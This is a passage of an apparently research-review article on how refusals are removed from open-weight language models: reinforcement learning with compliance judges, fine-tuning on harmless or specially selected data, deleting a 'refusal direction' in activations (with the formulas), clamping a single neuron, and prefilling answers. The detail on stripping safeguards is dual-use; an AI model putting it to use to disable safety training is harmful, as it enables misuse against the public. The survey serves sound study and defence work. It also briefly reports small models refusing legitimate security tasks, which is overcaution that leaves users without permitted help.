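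For Llama-3-8B, 10 requests produced a success rate of 89%, 64 produced 97% and 314 produced 98%. For Qwen3-8B, sampling more answers per request raised the rate from 84% to 94%.

The main benefit to an attacker is not having to supply harmful answers. Needing one request instead of 64 helps very little, because public benchmarks contain hundreds of them.

### Later work and the limits of a compliance score

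The result for ten requests is the closest independent support for the one-prompt claim, and it predates that claim by four months. Russinovich and colleagues repeatedly halved their training set, down to one prompt, on three models, and the combined score fell little. They also got similar results when they drew the full set from a different benchmark. But their one-prompt results all come from the same prompt, so it isn't clear how many other requests would work as well. They share their code only on request, to limit misuse, which also makes the result harder for others to check.

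Russinovich (2026) returned to the method in August in *Fool's Gold*, this time checking whether the answers were correct. The paper tests a defence that trains a model to give convincing but false answers once someone has removed its refusals. The same reinforcement learning method removed refusals from Qwen3-14B both with and without this defence. The share of answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests containing an error that would make the procedure fail was 7% to 8% without the defence and 53% to 65% with it. The judge model did not detect the errors, and in the most intensive attack it scored the defended model's answers above the reference level from an undefended one.

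The judge rewarded answers for being compliant and detailed, but not for being accurate. Training with such a judge can bring out what a model already knows, but it doesn't supply missing facts. Training on real answers can also make a model more accurate. After removing the defended model's refusals, Russinovich fine-tuned it on 100 answers from an unrelated model, and the share of critical details it got right rose from 16% to 38%. With falsified versions of the same answers, the share was 15%.

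Companies that offer hosted reinforcement learning can check the judge's scores as well as the prompts. The customer supplies the scoring program and the provider runs the training. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider mix some harmful answers in with the model's own before the customer's program scores them. If the program scores the planted answers higher, the provider reverses the scores, so that the training discourages harmful answers. In the paper's tests, planting one answer in each group reduced the trained model's harmfulness score from 28.6 to 6.1. A customer who knew about the check could raise the share of cases it missed from about 5% to 30% by marking down suspiciously good answers, but this also marked down some of the model's own harmful answers and spoiled the attack. With a downloaded model, the attacker runs both the training and the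 scoring, so nobody else can plant answers.

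## Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can remove some of a model's refusals even when the requests and answers in the training data are all harmless. This often happens by accident, and the people adapting the model never notice. An attacker can also do it deliberately, by selecting or arranging harmless examples to weaken the safety training as much as possible.

Harmless data is mainly useful to attackers for getting past the screening on hosted fine-tuning services, since an attacker who has the weights can train on harmful examples directly. For open-weight models, the more important risk is probably that users weaken safety training by accident, since so many people fine-tune these models for ordinary purposes.

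### Accidental loss of safety

Qi and colleagues reported this accidental loss of safety training in 2023, alongside their attacks with harmful examples. They fine-tuned their two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for models that discuss images. They went through each dataset once and used the officially recommended settings for Llama. The table shows harmfulness rates on the same 330 test requests as before.

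| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | Llama-2-7B-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

These increases are far smaller than the rise to 80% that 100 harmful examples caused in Llama, even though Alpaca has about 52,000 examples and Dolly about 15,000. In every case shown, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. More aggressive training settings generally did more damage, but extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so.

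Mixing in examples of refusals helped only partly. Adding 250 of them to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. With either amount, the rate was still about four times the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

### How much the measurements vary

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues later showed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that single measurements of this effect are unreliable. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly. They ran each combination five times with different random seeds, saved a copy after every pass through the data, and tested the copies on Sorry-Bench. Including a further experiment, they produced 150 fine-tuned copies.

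Harmful answers increased in every combination, but by varying amounts. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model's score for answering harmful requests was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Results also varied when the researchers tested the same copy repeatedly, because its output was partly random. This variation was generally greater after fine-tuning than before. A study that compares two defences using one run of each could easily mistake random variation for a real difference between them.

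A rise in compliance can also overstate the harm. In one case, the judge model marked a request for political insults as fulfilled when the answer was only a mild remark about the economy. Among answers that complied, toxicity rose clearly for Mistral after training on Dolly but changed much less for Llama.

Fraser and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of new content from that of training itself. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with the Llama model's own. Training on these answers increased harmfulness much less than training on the original ones, and one pass through the Dolly questions even made the model slightly safer. Fine-tuning therefore seems to increase harmfulness mostly by teaching the model to answer in an unfamiliar way.

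The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to their base versions. If the researchers used the base versions, part of the rise in harmful answers may come from the models learning to answer requests at all, since base models are trained only to complete text. The small effect of fine-tuning a model on its own answers would also be less informative, because a base model's answers would have taught it little about answering requests.

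When the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's hosted service, the model became less harmful. They infer that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model gets no such protection unless they add it themselves.

### Which ordinary datasets weaken refusals

The type of data matters a great deal, according to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026). The study covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and counts refusals as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Refusals weakened in 84 versions, including 81 of the 90 trained on general or coding instructions but only 3 of the 48 trained on school maths problems or medical exam questions, all of them versions of OLMo-2-13B.

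The losses were sometimes severe. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After LoRA training on 1,600 harmless instruction examples, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the dataset and the seed, and full fine-tuning raised compliance to between 54% and 84%. One fine-tuned version of Ministral-8B reached 92%, although the original model had already complied with 24%. The largest model in the study, Qwen3-32B, changed less, going from 2% to at most 22%.

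Refusals weakened early in training. In the runs where the researchers tracked this, compliance rose by a median of 22 points, and 9 of those points came in the first eighth of training, which was about 200 examples in the LoRA runs.

Studies disagree about how much training on maths problems weakens a model's safety. After training on the school maths problems, which came from the standard dataset GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests almost as often as before. But *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to protect refusals during fine-tuning, found that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K made the same model substantially less safe. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that training on GSM8K nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of conventionally pretrained models, but hardly changed that of models whose pretraining had included safety measures.

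Both studies of Llama-3.1-8B used LoRA rather than full fine-tuning, so the choice of method can't explain why their results disagree. Other training settings might explain it, given how much they mattered in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. For now, it seems safe to say only that maths data can weaken refusals but often doesn't.

Qi and colleagues had suggested that models might forget their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against it. The 2026 study tested one version of the forgetting idea. For each original model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When they applied the same probe to activations from the end of the request in the fine-tuned models, it still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138, including the one that complied with 92% of harmful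 requests.

The probe's readings did change at a later point, just before the answer begins. With its original cut-off, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there in the models whose refusals had weakened. The models evidently still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the distinction had less influence on how they began their answers. However, a probe shows only what information the activations contain, and the model may not use that information.

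### Selecting the most damaging examples

Qi and colleagues predicted that attackers might look for the harmless examples that weaken safety most. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, showed how to find such examples. They used keywords to remove examples from Alpaca that were openly harmful or that taught refusal. They then searched for harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in how the model processed them.

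One method chose the harmless examples whose activations were closest to those for ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The other chose harmless examples whose gradients pointed in similar directions to those of harmful ones, so training on them should also make harmful answers more probable. The researchers chose 100 examples by each method, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them, and tested it with 520 harmful requests. The attack success rate below counts only answers that the judge model gave the highest of five ratings.

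| 100 training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% |
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| Random Alpaca examples that ask for lists | 39.4% |
| Random Alpaca examples with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Random Alpaca examples involving maths | 56.3% |
| Selected from Alpaca by gradients | 66.5% |
| Selected from Alpaca by activations | 71.0% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

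The selected examples did as much damage as openly harmful ones, and many had a recognisable format. All the examples selected from Alpaca by activations had answers in lists or bullet points. When the researchers used hate speech as the harmful reference, 32 of the 100 examples selected by gradients were maths or unit-conversion questions. Format also mattered without selection by similarity. Rewriting the answers to random requests as lists, without changing their subject, raised the success rate from 13.0% to 55.5% (middle rows of the table).

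He and colleagues suggest that this has to do with how an answer begins. A refusal usually opens with an apology and a list opens with a number, so training on lists makes the model less likely to start with the words that lead into a refusal. They also found that the gradients of list and maths examples pointed very slightly towards those of harmful examples, with similarities of 0.05 for lists and 0.01 for GSM8K on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The gradients of random examples pointed very slightly away, at about −0.04. The researchers call these explanations initial conjectures.

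The selected examples also worked on models other than the one used to choose them, though less well. On Llama-3-8B, the 100 examples selected by activations gave a success rate of 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random ones. The gap was smaller on Gemma-7B, where the rates were 49.3% and 34.2%.

The same ranking could also help people avoid weakening a model by accident. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random GSM8K problems gave an attack success rate of 41.0%, while training on the 100 lowest-ranked problems gave 19.4%. But the model also learned less maths from the lowest-ranked problems, which raised its accuracy from 18.4% to only 19.2%, compared with 21.0% for the random problems. The safety benefit is uncertain because both attack success rates had standard deviations of about 17 points between runs.

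### Whether selection needs harmful examples

The activation method of He and colleagues needed ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The gradient method also needed safe answers to the same requests. Without them its ranking was useless, because the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples produced a higher success rate (53.1%) than the highest-ranked ones (46.6%). When the safe answers were included, the lowest-ranked examples produced a success rate of only 3.8%.

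Although the training set contained nothing harmful, its examples were chosen using harmful data. An attacker who holds the weights therefore gains little from this method, because Qi and colleagues had shown that ten harmful pairs are enough to attack Llama-2-7B-Chat directly.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, selected training examples without harmful references, using only the model and the harmless examples in Alpaca and Dolly. They looked for outliers, meaning examples that would change the model unusually strongly. The first version of the method mostly picked examples with answers of a few words. Training on these weakened refusals, but the resulting model gave harmful answers too short to be of much use. When the researchers corrected for length, the model's answers became more detailed.

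The test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues. A judge model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the original model averaged 1.18. Training on 100 random examples had practically no effect, with averages of 1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly. Training on 100 outliers raised the average to 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly, while training on openly harmful examples raised it to 3.55. The method of He and colleagues produced averages of 3.52 for Alpaca and 3.40 for Dolly, so its use of harmful references gave no clear advantage.

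The full datasets contain the same outliers but raised the average only to 1.38 and 1.61, apparently because thousands of other examples diluted the effect. However, Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness rose noticeably when outliers made up just 1% of a set of about 2,000 examples, especially when the model updated its weights after every few examples. An ordinary dataset could conceivably contain a few such outliers by chance.

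Selecting by format requires no harmful references either. He and colleagues used simple keywords to find list and maths examples. Fine-tuning on 100 list examples gave a success rate of 39.4%, and 100 maths examples gave 56.3%. But they had learned which formats to look for from examples they selected using harmful references.

### Arranging or altering harmless examples

Two other studies changed how ordinary harmless examples were presented to the model, without searching for especially damaging ones. *Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, October 2025) fine-tuned five open-weight models and five OpenAI models using only ten harmless questions. The judge gave credit for detailed, usable answers but not for a compliant tone alone. The attack success rate averaged 94.8%, compared with 97.3% for training on openly harmful examples and 38.7% for training on the whole of Alpaca.

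The special arrangement accounts for nearly all of this success, so the phrase "ten harmless examples" counts the questions correctly but omits the most important part of the method. When the researchers trained models on the same ten questions with ordinary answers and without the arrangement, success rates fell to near zero on many models. On Llama-2-7B, the rate dropped from 92.6% to 4.4%.

Xie and colleagues found something similar in an earlier attack by Qi and colleagues, which used ten examples to train a model to put obedience first. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the examples without changing their content, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 78% to 8% in the worst case. This suggests that the model did not learn to be obedient only from what the examples said. In their main results, a shuffled version still reached 50% on the same model, so the effect of the order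 must vary considerably.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (January 2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, systematically altered the answers in 1,000 Alpaca examples but kept them harmless. They tested thirteen open-weight models and also fine-tuned each one on unaltered Alpaca data. Their safety score is the percentage of answers that a judge model labels safe.

| Model and test | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Altered examples |
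|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 94 | 88 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Sorry-Bench | 79 | 35 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | 100 | 67 | 43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Sorry-Bench | 85 | 22 | 24 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning doesn't explain their results. The first row strongly supports this, since plain fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's Sorry-Bench score by only 6 points, while the altered examples lowered it by 61. But the results for five of the thirteen models don't support it, because plain fine-tuning left them with lower scores than the altered examples did. One of the five is GPT-OSS-20B, in the last row, where the difference was slight.

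The number of examples mattered more here than in the ten-example study. One or two hundred altered examples had a negligible effect, and the damage levelled off at about 1,000. Altering the same examples arbitrarily did not do comparable damage, which suggests that the damage depends on the particular change, not just on odd text in the answers.

The researchers did not require the models to stay useful and say that preserving utility was not a focus, but they measured it on some tasks. The Gemma 2 models largely kept their ability to write database queries, but GPT-OSS-20B lost much of it, and losses were larger on harder tasks such as mathematics. An attack might therefore look less effective on some of these models under a limit like the one Hossain and colleagues use.

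*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) offers a possible reason why arrangement matters so much. It argues that the important thing about a training example is whether it makes the model replace a refusal with an answer. A harmful request paired with a harmful answer does this, but so can an answered harmless request that a cautious model would wrongly refuse. If the model generalizes from such examples, it will also refuse fewer harmful requests. Ordinary harmless data contains few requests that a model would refuse, which fits the comparatively modest effect of such data in the paper's experiments.

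One comparison used two sets of training examples that had the same added words and the same harmless answers but arranged the words differently. Before training, the model refused 91% of the requests in one set and 94% in the other. After training, the attack success rate was 69% for the first set and 5% for the second. The researchers think the second arrangement let the model learn a superficial rule about where the words appeared without changing how it refused in general. They ran each condition only once and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but random variation is unlikely to account for a difference of 64 points.

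### Further training on plain text

All of these experiments used requests paired with answers. Developers can also adapt a model by continuing its pretraining on plain text, such as legal documents or medical journals. There is very little evidence on how this affects refusals, and no study seems to isolate the effect.

Of the experiments described so far, Halloran's comes closest to testing harmless plain text, because 98% of its fine-tuning set was harmless text completion. But the other 2% was openly harmful, and those 100 examples could have removed the refusals on their own. Training on plain text could plausibly weaken refusals, since it moves a model back towards completing text and away from answering as an assistant. It could also plausibly do less damage than instruction data, since it never trains the model to answer a request. Someone who fine-tunes a model on plain text would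 have to test its refusals afterwards to see whether they had weakened.

### How much ordinary data does by itself

Guo and colleagues tested thirteen open-weight models after fine-tuning on harmless data and after fine-tuning on an altered version of it. The average AdvBench score fell from 96 to 74 with the plain data and to 43 with the altered data, so plain fine-tuning accounts for roughly two-fifths of the damage on that test. On Sorry-Bench, the average fell from 77 to 37 with the plain data and to 28 with the altered data, so plain fine-tuning accounts for roughly four-fifths of the damage.

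The two tests used different judge models, which may explain some of this gap. The requests probably matter too, because AdvBench consists of blatantly harmful instructions, while Sorry-Bench also includes milder ones. Ordinary instruction data seems to remove the weaker refusals first, and an attacker needs more than that to remove the rest reliably.

The effect of plain fine-tuning is uncertain because studies of the same model have produced different results. After plain fine-tuning by Guo and colleagues, about 12% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to AdvBench were unsafe. In the study of 138 fine-tuned models, the same model complied with at least 34% of a mixture of AdvBench and HarmBench requests after fine-tuning on instruction data. The studies used different datasets, training settings and judges. Wang and colleagues also found that moderation tools flagged some examples in commonly used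 "benign" datasets, so this data is not always as harmless as the label suggests.

Fine-tuning on ten ordinary examples had almost no effect on many models, and 100 random examples from Alpaca produced a success rate of 13% in one study and no measurable harm in another. Ten or 100 harmless examples can match the effect of harmful data, but only if someone has carefully selected or arranged them. Ordinary data usually takes hundreds or thousands of examples to weaken refusals, and it seldom removes them as completely as harmful data does. Maths is the main exception, since 100 random GSM8K problems gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a success rate of 41%, although newer models mostly kept their refusals after training on many more.

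## Removing refusals by editing activations

Direction removal, the training-free method that Halloran compared with fine-tuning, requires a set of harmful and harmless requests but no answers to them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). It became popular under the name "abliteration" among people who publish "uncensored" versions of open-weight models.

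### Finding the direction and deleting it

The relevant activations are a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to these numbers. The list has 1,536 entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version. It can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran a model on harmful requests and then on harmless ones. They recorded the vectors just before the model began its answer and averaged them within each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

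r = (mean for harmful requests) − (mean for harmless requests)

Averaging cancels most of what is particular to each request, such as its subject and wording, and keeps what the harmful requests have in common. Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, which points the same way and has length 1. For any activation x, the product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along the refusal direction. Deleting that part leaves

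x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers per token, with a mean of (5, 6) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request produces the activation (4, 7). Its component along the refusal direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.8, 6.4), leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The component along the refusal direction is now 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the activation no longer passes a refusal signal to later layers.

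A harmless request with the activation (3, 1) has a component of 2.6 along the refusal direction. The edit changes the activation to (1.44, −1.08), whose component is also 0. The two requests still differ, but only at right angles to the refusal direction. The edit removes one of the two dimensions in this toy model, but would remove only one of 5,120 in a model with that many. It also changes the harmless request's activation, because the component wasn't already 0, and this may be one source of side effects.

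Someone running the model can make this subtraction each time it generates text, or change the weights once so that no layer's output has a component along r̂. Arditi and colleagues show that the two methods are mathematically equivalent. Changing the weights produces an ordinary model file that others can download and run.

### The data it needs

Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then used another 32 of each to choose the candidate that worked best with the least disruption. The total of 320 requests is more than many fine-tuning attacks use, but all came from public collections and were labeled only as harmful or harmless. The computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model was under $5.

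Nobody seems to have established the minimum number of requests needed. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so going from 32 to 128 only halves it. Later studies have used smaller sets, including one described below with a contrast set of 24 entries.

### Results on chat models

The researchers tested thirteen chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the edit and far fewer after it. Adding the direction r to the activations had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, for example, then declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals.

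They also measured attack success rates on a separate set of 159 harmful requests. The results depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

| Model | Original, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
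| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The last column matters most for open-weight models, since an attacker can leave out the system prompt. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the prompts' wording doesn't fully explain the difference between the two model families.

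The method still works on much newer models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested edited versions of three of them on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with five tries at each. The success rate was 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

### Reasoning models

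Qwen3-Next Thinking had the lowest rate of the three, and other studies have also found reasoning models harder to edit. In Halloran's comparison, direction removal cut refusals by an average of 74.4% in the instruction-tuned models but by only 29.3% in the reasoning models.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) offers a partial explanation. In an ordinary chat model, whether it will refuse has to be determined before it writes its first word, whereas in a reasoning model this can happen at any point in the reasoning. The researchers generated several pieces of reasoning for each request, then several final answers from each piece. Whether the model refused varied much less among answers that shared the same reasoning than across different pieces of reasoning, so the outcome was not fully determined beforehand. In one DeepSeek model, the first sentence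 of the reasoning often determined the outcome for a subset of borderline requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome tended to be determined more gradually.

Deleting the refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four of their models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value. The edited GPT-OSS-120B complied with almost everything, so reasoning alone evidently doesn't protect a model. However, Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the edited model's answers were correct, so it may have lost accuracy too.

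### Side effects

Arditi and colleagues found that the edit reduced the models' general abilities very little. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and grade-school maths rose or fell by no more than 1.5 points. These models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse, so the edit may affect it more directly than the other tests.

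Part of this loss comes from the method used to find the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for a direction that removes refusals while changing harmless answers as little as possible. Across seven models, deleting this direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 5.6 for the difference of means. The search needed compliant answers as targets, but the researchers got these from the model itself after deleting the difference-of-means direction.

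Other edited models have lost much more. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes an edited general-purpose model that refused only 7 of 100 test requests. Its scores on general tasks fell by an average of 12.3% of their original value, and by 27.8% on a hard set of graduate-level science questions. Its reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often. Someone who checked the model only on the data used to tune the edit could easily have missed this damage, because its word probabilities had barely shifted on that data.

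The edit can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two models and their edited versions predict whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the following week. They made 21,600 predictions, and the original models never refused the task. The edited versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for a Gemma 4 model and 7.4 for a Qwen3 model, and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Stated confidence fell very slightly in the edited Gemma model and rose clearly in the edited Qwen model. None of the models showed any skill at picking shares.

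Fafuła concludes that removing a model's refusals also changes how it makes other decisions. The experiment supports this for the two models tested. But both edited versions came from the same publisher, and the study did not compare them with models given random edits of similar size. The optimism might come from disturbing the weights in general or from that publisher's procedure.

### More than one refusal direction

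The original paper's title refers to a single direction, but the paper describes its result as an existence proof and leaves open what the direction represents, which might be harm or danger instead of refusal itself. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises later work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. This is consistent with the finding that probes still detected harmful requests in 138 fine-tuned models.

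Wollschläger and colleagues found that many directions can control refusals in the same model. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five directions at right angles to one another. Deleting any one of these directions, or a positive mixture of them, reduced refusals, though the mixtures worked less consistently as the number of directions grew.

When the researchers deleted one direction, the model's activations along another sometimes weakened in later layers, even if the two were at right angles, so such directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. The researchers therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other in this way, and found several, though each new one worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more of these together removed refusals more effectively than deleting the difference of means. The model seems to have several partly independent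 ways of refusing, so a defence that protects only one would leave the others vulnerable.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted requests into 11 groups by the reason for refusing them, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions too vague to answer and tasks a model can't perform. For each group they computed a direction from 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 that don't. The directions were clearly different. Their similarity was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

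Adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a plea of confusion. Deleting them gave less uniform results. The researchers pooled requests that the models normally refused and counted how many they answered after each edit. In Gemma 2, deleting a direction from any single group removed at most 14.1% of the refusals, while deleting one computed from a mixture of all 11 groups removed 81.1%. Deleting the mixed direction removed 69.5% in Llama 3 and 87.1% in Qwen.

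The variety of the requests may therefore matter more than their number. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from several collections, which could explain why one direction worked so broadly. But the low figures for single groups seem hard to reconcile with another result in Joad and colleagues' paper, unless the two tests differed in some important way. They report that deleting a safety direction made refusals of unsafe requests collapse, while 30% to 50% of the refusals of vague or impossible requests remained.

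The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features. They found a small core of features shared by most kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to certain subjects or styles. This helps to reconcile the studies, because editing activations along a single direction that overlaps with the shared core can remove most refusals, even though refusals also involve many other features.

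### A single neuron

In May 2026, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi at Apple reported an even smaller edit in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*. A neuron here is one unit inside a layer, and its activation is a single number. A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the largest one tested has over two million. The researchers held one neuron's activation at a fixed value while the model processed each request and wrote its answer.

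Across seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on an average of 91.7% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 93.1% for deleting the refusal direction throughout the network. The attack lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test by an average of 8.8 points, and by 18.2 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A version that adjusts the neuron's value to each request reduced the average loss to 0.6 points and succeeded 90.4% of the time.

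Although the edit changes only one neuron, finding that neuron took more data than finding the direction did. The researchers began with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues had. They also needed examples of each model's usual refusal phrases to calculate which neurons made refusing more likely. They then tried the five most promising neurons at many different values on another 191 harmful requests.

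Qwen3-14B had at least three neurons that were each enough on their own to suppress refusals, so the result also doesn't show that refusal resides in one place. In every model, the most effective intervention was to set the neuron to a much larger value, with the opposite sign, than it normally takes on harmful requests, rather than to switch it off. Each neuron pushes the model's activations along its own fixed direction, so forcing it hard the other way may work much like subtracting a refusal direction.

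Kazemi and colleagues found that the same neurons in four Qwen3 base models responded differently to most harmful and harmless requests before any safety training. Safety training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusing, at least in these models. The study covered only two model families, with Qwen3's reasoning switched off. Its judges assessed whether answers were coherent or unsafe, but not whether they were correct.

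### More compliance without more competence

Models sometimes refuse legitimate security work, such as repairing vulnerable code, because it resembles hacking. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) tested whether removing refusals would help with this work without making the models comply with requests for misuse. Their main experiment used three small Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, with 30 security tasks, 20 general tasks and 10 requests for misuse.

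| Condition | Security tasks refused | Security score | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random direction deleted | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction deleted | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions deleted | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| LoRA training on security tasks | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

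Deleting the refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the security score only from 0.46 to 0.50. Deleting a random direction reduced refusals of security tasks just as much, so the small gain in the security score may be unrelated to the refusal direction. In an earlier trial with fewer tasks, deleting the refusal direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12.

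Removing refusals could raise the security score only a little, because the original models refused just 17% of the tasks. If a refusal scores zero, the models averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted, so removing every refusal would have raised the overall score to roughly that level. These small models were limited mostly by lack of skill. A more capable model that refused most of the tasks could gain far more.

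The rise in unsafe compliance is better established, because the random direction had no such effect. But the experiment was small. With ten requests to each of three models, the number of answers judged unsafe rose from 3 to 14 out of 30. The rule-based scoring counted an answer as unsafe if it didn't refuse and contained step-by-step language, which doesn't show that the answer would work. Still, the researchers estimated the direction from a contrast set of only 24 entries, which suggests that even very small sets can weaken refusals.

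Deleting four directions left unsafe compliance at 0.10, which is odd because removing more of the refusal signal should weaken refusals at least as much as removing less. Twenty-four entries may be too few to estimate four directions well. Wollschläger and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their independent directions, so this result is weak evidence that deleting several directions is safer.

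The highest security score came from LoRA training on 240 synthetic examples of security work. The rule-based scoring may partly reward a model for learning the expected form of an answer. On four repair tasks where the researchers ran the models' code, the original model passed one and the trained model passed two.

### Starting the model's answer

Some methods, such as prefilling, need no dataset. To prefill an answer, someone running a model locally writes its opening words as well as the request. If those words imply that the model has agreed to help, the model often continues with the answer. Prefilling doesn't directly change the weights or activations, so it isn't tampering in the sense used here, but it gets past the same safety training.

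Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each, on 50 models from six providers. When they counted a request as answered if any of these 115 attempts succeeded, the success rate approached 100% for nearly all the models. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant of the six large, recent models they compared most closely, but it still answered 75% of the requests.

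Part of this success comes from the number of attempts, since DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests within 115 ordinary tries. When each model was limited to five tries with the kind of opening that worked best on it, success ranged from 74% to over 90% for five of the six models and was about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

Most of the prefilled openings came from a model whose refusals someone had already removed, so the attack relied on an earlier one. Prefilling can also make a model perform worse. When the openings made GPT-OSS-120B skip its reasoning, almost all of them lowered its score on a maths test by 10 to 54 points, while most openings lowered Qwen3-Next's score little or not at all.

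In a preliminary comparison, another model judged which answers were clearer, more complete and more detailed. It chose the prefilled answers in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the edited models' answers in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two versions of Qwen3-Next. Prefilling must also be repeated for every request, whereas an edited model keeps complying without further work.

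## Why so little data is enough

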